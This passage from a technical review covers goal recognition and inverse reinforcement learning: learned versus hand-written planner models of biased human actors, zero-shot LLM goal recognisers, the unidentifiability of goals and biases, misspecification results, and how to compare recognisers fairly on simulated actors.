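| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 71.3% |

*How often each method ranked the true destination first. Guessing would give about 4%.*

The network worked as well on new walkers as on familiar ones, so it had learned something general about how to use a person's record. The written planner was still better in three of the four comparisons, but it had an advantage because it assumed that people take nearly shortest paths, as the simulated walkers did. The experiment therefore does not show which method would do better with people who take habitual detours or plan badly.

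The network recovered preferences fairly well but beliefs poorly. It got about 76% of individual beliefs right, whereas always answering "open" would have got about 86% right, because few places were believed closed. Its F1-score for identifying places believed closed was between 0.33 and 0.40, compared with 0.24 for labelling every place closed. Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

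An explicit belief estimate could also be used to predict what the walker would do if her beliefs were different. Simulated walkers never head for a place they believe is closed. But when Doering and colleagues changed the network's belief estimate so that the true destination was marked as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only about 2 percentage points. Changing the preferences had a much larger effect.

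It is also unclear whether making the network base its predictions on explicit estimates of preferences and beliefs improves accuracy. In the main results, the network beat a similar one without this restriction, but in a further test with more training runs, the unrestricted network led 25% to 20%. Doering and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on being able to inspect and edit the estimates.

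A larger obstacle to using this method on real people is that nobody can supply their true beliefs as training data. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as whether someone changes route only after a closure is announced. Past destinations could be a rough guide to preferences.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Large language models have learned from an enormous, mostly written record of human behaviour, so they might recognise goals without demonstrations of the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested this on standard planning problems. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models the rules of each domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, and asked them to score each goal. The models got no examples and no extra training.

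A model counted as accurate if it gave the true goal its top score, even if other goals tied with it. Precision also accounted for the number of tied goals, so a four-way tie that included the true goal scored a quarter of a point.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions visible | Accuracy, 30% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
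| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS, a small model with downloadable weights, improved steadily as it was given more of the actions, and nearly matched the landmark method when given all of them. Its apparent lead with 10% of the actions came from returning more tied goals, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Qwen often returned nothing usable.

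GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as reliance on prior expectations that the model failed to revise in light of the evidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the flat accuracy exaggerates the failure. GPT-4o named 4.1 goals on average with 10% of the plan and 1.8 with all of it, which doubled its precision, so it evidently made some use of the evidence. Its perfect accuracy in the simplest domain is also misleading, because there were only two candidate goals and it named 1.9 of them on average when 10% of the actions were visible.

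The amount of reasoning may explain some of the differences. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The instructions also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to score the goals without working through the evidence. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, and one explanation wrongly stated that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list, which is a bias in the recogniser rather than the actor.

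OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. They also don't show whether a language model can allow for human error, because the benchmark excluded incorrect observations and its actors had no human-like systematic biases.

Other systems use the language model as only one part of a Bayesian recogniser. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and the robot doesn't know which design the person has in mind. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would plausibly do, and the robot compares the predictions with what the person did. The language model replaces the planner model, so the robot doesn't need an optimal policy for every goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented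 Inverse Planning* (2025) uses the language model to propose the hypotheses as well.

This division of labour seems promising for modelling biased actors. A language model may well predict that a tired cook will forget the salt, even if no engineer thought of that mistake. The gain depends on whether the model predicts the mistakes people make, and at about the rate they make them. Researchers could test both by comparing its predictions with recordings of people.

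### Choosing between a learned and a written model

A learned planner model needs enough data to capture exceptions as well as habits. Seven demonstrations per goal were enough for GRAIL partly because its simulated actor never broke its habit. If the walker takes the park on nine grocery trips out of ten, there is a 48% chance that seven recorded trips will include no exception. A cloned policy could then give an eastward start a probability near zero. Adding one imaginary trip in each direction avoids this by raising that probability to 1/9. A hand-written model of the habit can need less data because it has only one parameter, which trips to any destination near the park can help to estimate.

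The difference grows when the goals change. If a new bakery opens, GRAIL cannot recognise trips to it until someone has recorded several. At seven demonstrations per goal, GRAIL needs 140 for a neighbourhood with 20 destinations. A written planner needs only the bakery's location, if we assume that the walker is as impatient or forgetful on the way there as anywhere else. The planner that Shah and colleagues learned has the same advantage, because it takes the rewards as an input.

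Changes in the surroundings cause a similar problem. If the park closes for repairs, a cloned policy still predicts that the walker will go north, whereas a written planner with an up-to-date map finds another route. Elhadad and colleagues kept the environment fixed in their experiments and left such changes to future work. According to *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), methods that imitate actions directly often need a lot of data and break easily. The paper instead uses a language model to write a short program that describes the person's behaviour. People can read this program, and it requires fewer assumptions than a conventional planner model.

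A hand-written model depends on someone choosing the right form of bias. A hyperbolic discounter is the wrong model for a person who forgets, however carefully its k is fitted. A cloned policy would pick up the forgetful person's behaviour without anyone having to identify the cause. For a robot that serves the same few people in the same kitchen, that may matter more than the ability to handle new goals. Where goals and places change often, a hand-written planner with a few fitted parameters looks like the better choice. Shah and colleagues favoured a middle ground, with some flexibility to learn from data and some built-in knowledge of human biases.

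Explaining why people act as they do matters most when the system is meant to help them. A hand-written model can distinguish a walker who gave in to the temptation of a doughnut from one who wanted it all along. A learned policy can do so only if its training data distinguish the two cases, which is not possible with recordings that show only where people ended up. Recordings of failed plans are harder still to label, because the person never reaches their goal.

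## Whether goals and biases can be told apart

Someone who walks into a doughnut shop may have wanted a doughnut, or may have wanted something else and given in to temptation. A goal recogniser whose planner model includes temptation can represent both explanations, but the person's actions may not favour either one. Two different goals sometimes predict exactly the same actions when each is combined with a different bias.

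### One action, two explanations

A cook has mixed flour, butter and water. She may be making flatbread, which needs salt, or biscuits, which need sugar. The salt and sugar are in identical jars, with the salt on the left. A kitchen robot knows which jar is which, but the cook may believe the salt is on the right. She reaches for the jar she believes holds the ingredient she needs 95% of the time. The table gives the (invented) probability that she reaches for the left jar.

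| Her goal | Knows which jar is which | Has them the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Flatbread | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Biscuits | 0.05 | 0.95 |

She reaches for the left jar. Either she is making flatbread and knows which jar is which, or she is making biscuits and has confused them. If the robot considers the two beliefs equally likely, this reach has a likelihood of 0.5 under either goal, so with equal priors on the goals the posterior stays at 0.5. The two explanations remain equally probable even if she goes back to the same jar ten times for the same dough.

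Observing her act on a known goal can break the tie. Suppose the robot earlier saw her use the right-hand jar to salt the pasta water. It can then assign a probability of 0.95 to her being mistaken about which jar is which. When she now reaches for the left jar, the posterior probability that her goal is biscuits is 0.905.

The robot could also use an action that depends on her goal but not on her belief about the jars. Suppose she hadn't made pasta, but got out the vanilla after reaching for the left jar. If cooks get out vanilla 60% of the time when making biscuits and 3% of the time when making flatbread, the posterior probability that she is making biscuits is 0.95. The probability that she has confused the jars is then 0.91, so the robot has good reason to warn her.

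### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that this ambiguity between goals and biases is universal and that preferring simple explanations does not remove it. They considered inverse reinforcement learning, where the unknown is a whole reward function.

1. A person has a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, π = p(R).
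2. For any reward function at all, some planner produces π. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the pair of planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can describe.
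4. Any pair that explains the behaviour also contains a description of π, because applying p to R produces it. No such pair can be much simpler than π.
5. A few lines of code can turn π into several absurd pairs, so these are among the simplest explanations.
6. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It is therefore probably more complex than the absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

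The absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, look like this for the cook.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts this way regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does everything for its own sake and never makes a mistake |
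| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always chooses the worst option |

If someone seems to pursue certain goals fairly well, an observer can also explain her behavior by supposing that she has the opposite goals and pursues them equally badly. This explanation takes about as much code to describe as the sensible one.

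Armstrong and Mindermann proved steps 2 and 5 for programming languages that can express basic operations, such as negation, briefly. Step 6 is a conjecture. They support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so even this one bias takes many numbers to describe. They also note that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it.

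The conjecture seems plausible, and the argument is still strong without it, because the earlier steps already show that simplicity doesn't identify the right pair. However, two explanations that take "about as much code" can differ in length by enough to matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. Simplicity might therefore favour either a sensible explanation or its mirror image, since the proof doesn't establish which is shorter.

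Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions do not come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

### How far the argument reaches with a short list of goals

Whoever writes a goal recogniser's list of goals is already making normative assumptions. The robot's list includes flatbread and biscuits, but not "whatever she happens to do" or "avoid making flatbread". This rules out two of the three degenerate pairs and most of the mirror images.

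A planner that ignores the goal remains a problem, because it fits every goal on the list equally well. A recogniser that assigned all its probability to this planner would never update its prior over goals. People do sometimes briefly act this way, as when someone drives towards the office on a Saturday out of habit, wherever she means to go. But a recogniser can give the planner a low prior or leave it out.

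With a few goals and a few planner models, a designer can check for ambiguity. The designer takes every two combinations of goal and planner model that have different goals, and compares the probabilities they give to each sequence of actions the recogniser might observe. If these all match, observing the actor's actions in that setting can never distinguish the two combinations. The general impossibility result no longer applies, but the jar example shows that this can still happen with a short list of sensible goals and planner models. The check also covers only the explanations on the list. If the cook is really making crackers, or has forgotten that she already added the salt, the robot may find no ambiguity and still be wrong.

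### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

Reddy and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues in one of their two methods, used tasks with known rewards to learn how people plan. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, such a task shows only what the planner does with one reward function. Logically, the cook could tell the jars apart when she salts water and still confuse them when she bakes. A known goal therefore helps only if the bias carries over to other tasks. This is a safe assumption for a belief about jars that nobody has moved, but less safe for a bias that differs between chocolate and wine.

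**Near-optimality.** Suppose only one cook in ten confuses the jars. Reaching for the left one is then enough to give flatbread a posterior of 0.86. Assuming near-optimality also rules out the mirror images, in which people systematically defeat their own aims. But it breaks the tie by presuming that this cook is like most others. When the robot sees this reach and guesses flatbread, the cook is actually making biscuits 14% of the time. About two thirds of the cooks it misjudges are the ones it could have helped, because they have confused the jars.

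Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Asking about the goal is easier in goal recognition, because most people can say, for example, what they are baking. Asking about the bias would be less useful, because a cook who is wrong about which jar is which would be as confident as one who is right.

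Banerjee and colleagues note that research on drivers' attention already uses gaze and reaction times. A driver who looks straight at a patch of ice and then crosses it probably accepted the risk, while one who never looked at it may not have noticed it.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a full house, which only an unlikely hand would beat. She may want to win the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Knowing how Alice reached her decision could help tell them apart. If she were a program, the code could show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. With a person, one could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand,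 although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting people this way already relies on normative assumptions.

Changing the situation can also help distinguish between explanations. If the robot labels the jars, the cook's next reach will reveal her goal, because she can no longer confuse them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem. An agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, which limits how well an observer can predict what it will do when conditions change.

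Even when the planner model is fixed, rewards can remain ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a recent condition that makes them exactly identifiable: in every state, some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero. The other rewards can then be measured relative to that zero, much as biases can be measured relative to a known goal.

### What a wrong planner model costs

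How much error a wrong assumption about the planner causes depends partly on what the recogniser infers. The main theorems are about reward functions, and their conditions determine how much they imply about goals.

Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the average error in the inferred reward, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that a single reward function fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Their own counterexample is a 3-by-3 grid where moving up is the best action when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

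They also ran a test close to goal recognition, in which the unknown was the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. They trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The recogniser modelled the planner as a mixture of this imitation policy and a near-optimal one, and its estimate of the pad's position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share rose. This is encouraging, but the landings came from the imitation policy, not directly from the people. The mixture also approached the correct model along a single path, so the test does not show that every small error in the model is harmless.

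*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors each standard planner model can tolerate, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function. A model that assumes optimal actors tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still finds a reward function with the right optimal behaviour if the actor takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, so a wrong β is harmless in this setting. A walker who takes a wrong turn every time she smells a bakery does not meet this condition, because her most common action there is a mistake. None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate or the dynamics.

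That result required a perfect match, so it left open whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount rate or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward and for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined. Their third criticism is that Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between rewards, which is small between a tiny reward and its negative even though the two favour opposite behaviour.

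These are worst-case results. They establish that some reward function would mislead the observer badly, not that a typical one would.

### What carries over from rewards to goals

Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For example, if only a single step earns a reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which behaviour is optimal. Many goal-recognition problems are like this, with one reward for reaching the goal. This no longer holds if the route includes temptations or costly steps, because the discount rate then affects which route is best.

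More generally, their 2024 paper shows that a planner model tolerates small errors in behaviour if and only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different behaviour. When every reward function is possible, this condition fails for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. With only a short list of possible goals, it holds as long as no two goals lead to the same behaviour.

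How much model error a recogniser can tolerate depends on how strongly the actions favour the true goal. Suppose each action favours the true goal over its rival by an average factor of 1.5, and every probability in the planner model is correct to within a factor of 1.2. The likelihood ratio can be wrong by at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per step, which is less than 1.5, so evidence for the true goal still accumulates. If the probabilities are off by a factor of 1.3, the error can reach 1.69 and the recogniser may become increasingly confident in the wrong goal.

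| Result | Main conditions | With a short list of goals |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny model error can ruin inference (Hong and colleagues) | Continuous actions; errors exactly where the actor was observed | Still possible in principle, but contrived |
| Average error is limited (Hong and colleagues) | Unique reward; strong log-concavity | Does not apply directly, since a list has no smooth scale of rewards |
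| A wrong β is harmless (Skalse and Abate) | Unlimited data; actor otherwise Boltzmann-rational | β can still change the ranking when data are limited |
| A slightly wrong discount rate can mislead badly (Skalse and Abate) | Almost any reward function possible | Often harmless if reaching the goal is the only reward |
| Slightly wrong dynamics can mislead badly (Skalse and Abate) | Almost any reward function possible | Small errors are often harmless; large false beliefs are not |

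The jar example illustrates the last row. Whenever the cook has confused the jars and reaches for the one she believes is right, a robot that assumes she knows which is which will assign a probability of 0.95 to the wrong goal.

### When even the right model leaves a tie

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a correct model of how an impatient person plans isn't enough for an observer to tell what that person would do with more patience. In one example, someone can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits, or go home at either of the first two stages. The first row below gives the paper's rewards, and the second gives an invented alternative.

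| What she wants | Buying | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| To own a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a woman considering a gym membership is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third. If she wants to be fit, buying the membership and then exercising seems to be worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has bought it, exercising seems to be worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. If she only wants to own a membership, buying also seems to be worth 1 and exercising −1. Both versions of her behave identically at any β, so the recogniser cannot distinguish them however often it observes them. With enough patience, only the version who wants to be fit would exercise, so an assistant should encourage only that version.

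Skalse and Abate proved that, in almost any environment where episodes must end, every reward function has a counterpart like this. The two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the impatient actor but different behaviour in a patient one, unless both actors discount a one-step delay equally. A short list of candidate goals may happen to exclude the counterpart, but both goals in this example are realistic.

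Changing the environment helps to tell the goals apart here too. Suppose the gym offers her a binding appointment when she buys the membership. If she wants to be fit, she should accept, because at that point exercising seems to be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. If she only wants the membership, she should refuse, because exercising seems to be worth −1/2.

### Why biased behaviour can be more informative

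A bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants, as it did with the habitual walker and the short-sighted driver. In 2021, Chan and colleagues simulated actors with several kinds of bias and gave the observer the correct planner model. In 20 random decision problems, every kind of bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward better from the biased actor than from an optimal one.

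As with the driver, the explanation is that optimal behaviour is often identical for several different rewards. In one of their grids, an actor stands near a hole, with two prizes in opposite directions. An optimal actor moves away from the hole whichever prize is worth more. An over-optimistic actor heads straight for the better prize despite the risk of falling in, so its path reveals which prize it wants.

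Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1, 2 or 3, and an observer wants to know which. An optimal actor always chooses A, so the observer learns nothing about the difference from its choices. A Boltzmann-rational actor with β = 1 chooses A 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the observer can infer the difference from a long enough record. Chan and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

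These results depend on knowing how the actor plans. Many of the stronger biases made inference worse even with the correct model, and using the wrong model usually did more harm than the bias itself.

The same is true of the cook. If the robot knows that she has the jars the wrong way round, it can infer the right goal from her reach 95% of the time, just as it could if she knew which was which. The tie appears only when the robot doesn't know which kind of cook it is watching. A robot that works with her every day should find out early which jar she thinks holds the salt, because it can then learn something about her goal from every later reach.

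## Comparing planner models fairly on simulated actors

A robot that meets a new cook doesn't know how she plans, so its designer needs to know how well each planner model performs on every kind of cook the robot might meet. Simulated actors are the practical way to find out, because researchers can set their biases and goals. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that researchers can't choose a real person's biases and rarely know for certain what the person wanted.

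### Every model on every actor

The comparison needs a grid, with a row for each way the actor might plan and a column for each planner model. An invented example uses the earlier maze with the single-use key. The actor is equally likely to want the blue gem or the red one, and the recogniser sees only where the actor goes first. The far door leads to the blue gem, the near door to a dead end, and the red gem lies in the open.

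| Actor | Wants blue: far door | Wants blue: near door | Wants blue: red gem | Wants red: red gem | Wants red: each door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with rare slips | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Noisy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Limited | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Tempted | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The limited actor often takes the near door because that door looks closer to the blue gem. The tempted actor sets out for the blue gem but often gives in to the red one, though blue still counts as its true goal. The next table gives the expected log loss for every pairing. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to the two goals would score 0.69.

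| Actor | Efficient model | Noisy model | Limited model | Temptation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | **0.11** | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Noisy | 0.93 | **0.59** | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Limited | 0.30 | 0.43 | **0.13** | 0.49 |
| Tempted | 1.23 | 0.64 | 1.25 | **0.57** |

The lowest number in every row is on the diagonal, where the model matches the actor. This is guaranteed, because no posterior has a lower expected log loss than the one computed from the actor's true probabilities. A study that simulates a bias and finds that a recogniser with the same bias beats an efficient model has therefore confirmed a result that was known in advance. Such a study can still show how large the gain is and whether an approximate algorithm achieves it. The same caution applies to GRAIL, which Elhadad and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of behaviour.

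Four kinds of off-diagonal result say more about whether a biased model is worth using:

- *The biased model on efficient actors.* Assuming temptation where there is none raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.31.
- *A noisy model on biased actors.* On the tempted actor, the temptation model beats the efficient model by 0.66 but the noisy model by only 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from expecting more mistakes, which requires no theory of temptation.
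- *The biased model on actors with a different bias.* On the limited actor, the temptation model scores 0.49, which is worse than the efficient model's 0.30.
- *The right bias at the wrong strength.* Nobody will know a real person's parameters exactly.

Chan and colleagues tested much of this grid for reward inference, including models that assumed the wrong strength of bias and some that assumed the wrong type. However, their main comparison fixed the Boltzmann model's β at 10 for every actor. Fitting β to each kind of actor would have made the Boltzmann model a stronger baseline, and the noisy column above shows how much that could matter.

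If all four actors are equally common, the noisy model has the lowest average loss, at 0.49, although it is the best choice for only one of them. The temptation model averages 0.52, and the other two average 0.64 each. A single average is therefore of little use unless the mix of actors resembles the people the system will observe.

Planner models should be compared within each row, where the actor is the same, because some actors' goals are harder to infer under any model. This also complicated Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mismatch tests of search-based recognition. The inference algorithm should stay the same across columns, as it did when Shah and colleagues compared learned and assumed planners in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A study would need about 210 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.06 gap on the tempted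 actor, even with both recognisers judging the same episodes.

### Tasks, goals and observations

A bias can affect the results only in tasks where it changes what the actor does. A corridor has one shortest route, so a habitual walker looks like any other. On an open grid, a goal four steps east and four steps north has 70 shortest routes, and a habit of choosing one of them is strong evidence. Limited planning matters most where there are dead ends. A designer could make a biased model look essential or useless by choosing the mix of tasks, so a fair test includes both tasks where the bias changes behavior and tasks where it doesn't, and reports the results for each separately.

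The number of candidate goals determines the accuracy of random guessing, but the similarity of the goals also matters. In *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) measured this with a recognisability score. Each fact in the true goal contributes 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that include it. A goal with three facts, one of them shared with one other candidate, scores ½ + 1 + 1 = 2.5. They used a rescaled version to sort 900 problems into nine levels of difficulty. The accuracy of GRNet, their neural recogniser, rose with recognisability, most clearly when it was given only 30% of the actions.

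*Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) found that in a widely used collection of test problems covering 13 domains, the candidate goals in a problem nearly always contain the same number of facts. Such problems don't test how a recogniser handles goals of different sizes, such as making coffee and making a whole breakfast.

The same level of observability can also provide different amounts of evidence in different domains. In the problems used by *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, 10% of a plan averaged one action in the simplest domain and 5.7 actions in the one with the longest plans. That benchmark draws the visible actions at random from the whole plan, so at 30% observability the recogniser has a 30% chance of seeing the actor's last action. An assistant that has to act early sees only the beginning of a plan, so a test for it should hide everything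 after that.

When a recogniser learns from data, the results also depend on how researchers split the data between training and testing. The test should use new tasks by familiar people if a robot will serve the same cook for years, and new people if it will work in a shop. Doering and colleagues tested their pedestrian model both ways, with similar results, and also kept some patterns of false belief out of the training data. With half of each walk visible and an unfamiliar pattern of belief, the model ranked the true destination first in 34.4% of walks by familiar walkers and 38.0% of walks by new ones, compared with about 36% for both groups when the patterns were familiar. The model evidently did not rely on having seen a particular walker or pattern before, though every test used the same map.

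Benchmarks often take several samples of visible actions from one plan. All the samples from a plan should go on the same side of the train/test split, or a learned recogniser may do well by memorising the plan.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of episodes in which the true goal ranks first | Ignores confidence |
| F1-score | Combines precision and recall for each goal, usually averaged over goals | Ignores confidence |
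| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal | Mixes errors of ranking with errors of confidence |
| Calibration | Whether goals given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time | A recogniser that only repeats accurate priors can be perfectly calibrated |
| Convergence point | The earliest observation from which the true goal's probability stays above 0.5 | With many goals, the true one can lead without reaching 0.5 |

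The definition of the convergence point comes from Treger and Kaminka. The F1-score is most useful when some goals are much more common than others. If 90 of 100 walks go to work and the other 10 go to the grocery, a recogniser that always predicts "work" has an accuracy of 0.90 but an average F1-score of only 0.47, because it never identifies a grocery trip.

All four models have 68% accuracy on the tempted actor in the grid above, counting a tie as half correct. When the actor goes to the red gem, they all make red the most likely goal, and they differ only in the probabilities they assign. Accuracy alone would suggest that modelling temptation makes no difference, but the log loss ranges from 0.57 to 1.25.

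Two measures can also rank recognisers in opposite orders. Suppose recognisers A and B judge the same ten episodes, each with two candidate goals. A always gives its favoured goal a probability of 0.99 and is right eight times. B always gives its favoured goal a probability of 0.70 and is right seven times.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Log loss | 0.93 | 0.61 |
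| Net benefit if wrong help costs 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Net benefit if wrong help costs 5 | −2 | 0 |

*Helping with the right goal gains 1. The assistant helps whenever its stated probability makes the expected benefit positive.*

A has the better accuracy and B the better log loss, and which is more useful depends on how harmful a mistake is. When wrong help carries a penalty of 5, B's modest confidence keeps it from helping at all, while A helps every time and does worse than if it had never helped. However, A's problem is easier to fix. Lowering its stated probability from 0.99 to 0.80 would reduce its log loss to 0.50, below B's, whereas no adjustment to B's confidence would improve its ranking of the goals. It is therefore worth recalibrating every recogniser on separate data before comparing log losses.

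A fair comparison also needs a rule for ties, because the observations sometimes fit several goals equally well and it seems unfair to penalise a recogniser for returning them all. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, proposed comparing the recogniser's answer with a *reference solution set*. For each goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations by the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall. A goal belongs to the set if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for the plan the actor followed. If the actor took 14 steps where 10 would have done, the set includes every goal with a ratio of at most 1.4.

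This is a reasonable standard for recognisers that use only cost, but it could penalise one that models a bias. When the habitual walker sets off east, both the grocery and work are in the set. A recogniser that models her habit and returns only work would appear to have missed the grocery.

### Habits of the software that made the data

Simulated actors can have unintended biases. A software planner that finds several equally good plans has to pick one, and its search method may favour the same kind every time. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard datasets all have this bias because heuristic search planners generated them. A recogniser could do well on this data but fail on an actor who reaches the same goal another way.

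To fix this, they generate several plans for each goal with a top-k planner, which finds the k best plans. They used k = 5 and hid some of the actions in each plan. The *Version Coverage Score* is the share of these partly hidden plans, or versions, for which the recogniser finds the right goal. They call a recogniser resilient on a goal if its score reaches a chosen threshold. In one example, an actor stacks four lettered blocks and a landmark-based recogniser sees half of the actions. It identifies the goal in one of the five versions, a score of 0.2.

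The full test used the same recogniser. The table shows its precision (the share of selected goals that were correct) at increasing thresholds.

| Actions visible | At least 1 of 5 versions correct | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

With 10% of the actions visible, precision falls from 57% to 13%, while accuracy falls only from 89% to 76%. Accuracy here counts every goal that the recogniser correctly accepts or rejects. If the recogniser names a single wrong goal out of 20 candidates, it errs only on that goal and the true one, so its accuracy is still 90%. Precision is therefore more informative.

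The drop is large, but it is not clear how much of it comes from planner bias. Getting all five versions right is harder than getting one right, whichever planner produced the plans. On the old dataset, the recogniser's accuracy was 85% with 10% of the actions visible and 95% with 50% visible. If it has to solve only three of the five new versions, the figures are 82% and 97%, close to the old results. The versions also differ in which actions are visible. Since every plan for a goal includes its landmarks, the choice of plan should matter little to this recogniser when all actions are visible, and the last row supports this. When only 10% are visible, accuracy depends heavily on whether those few actions include a landmark. Giving the recogniser five random samples from a single plan would show how much of the drop comes from sampling alone, but Abdelwahed and colleagues do not report this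 test.

Earlier evidence from Chiari and colleagues is more reassuring. They trained GRNet on plans from one planner, LPG, and drew half of the test plans from another, LAMA. GRNet performed about equally well on plans from either planner. But LPG and LAMA are both heuristic planners of the kind that Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise, so their plans may share some patterns. Testing several recognisers on multi-plan data would help settle the question. For now, generating several plans per goal is a sensible precaution, especially for learned recognisers, which can learn patterns that come from the software planner rather than the actor.

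### How timing helps, and when it misleads

How long an actor thinks can also be evidence about its goal, if the recogniser can model what makes the actor think longer. In *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023) compared a timing model that matched the simulated actor with one that matched it only roughly. The actor searches ahead before each move and tends to search longer when its two best options look about equally good. The number of search steps serves as its thinking time. Since standard datasets contain no timing, Zhang and colleagues added thinking times from this actor to existing plans in ten domains.

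The matched timing model ran the actor's own search for each candidate goal and compared the predicted times with the observed ones. The rougher model skipped the search and estimated the time from how close the two best options looked. The recogniser received the first quarter of each plan. The scores below combine the true goal's average rank across the domains, so lower is better, and guessing would score 10.

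| Timing model | Timing added to the evidence from actions | Timing used only to break ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Matched | 3.82 | 4.43 |
| Rough | 7.10 | 6.16 |

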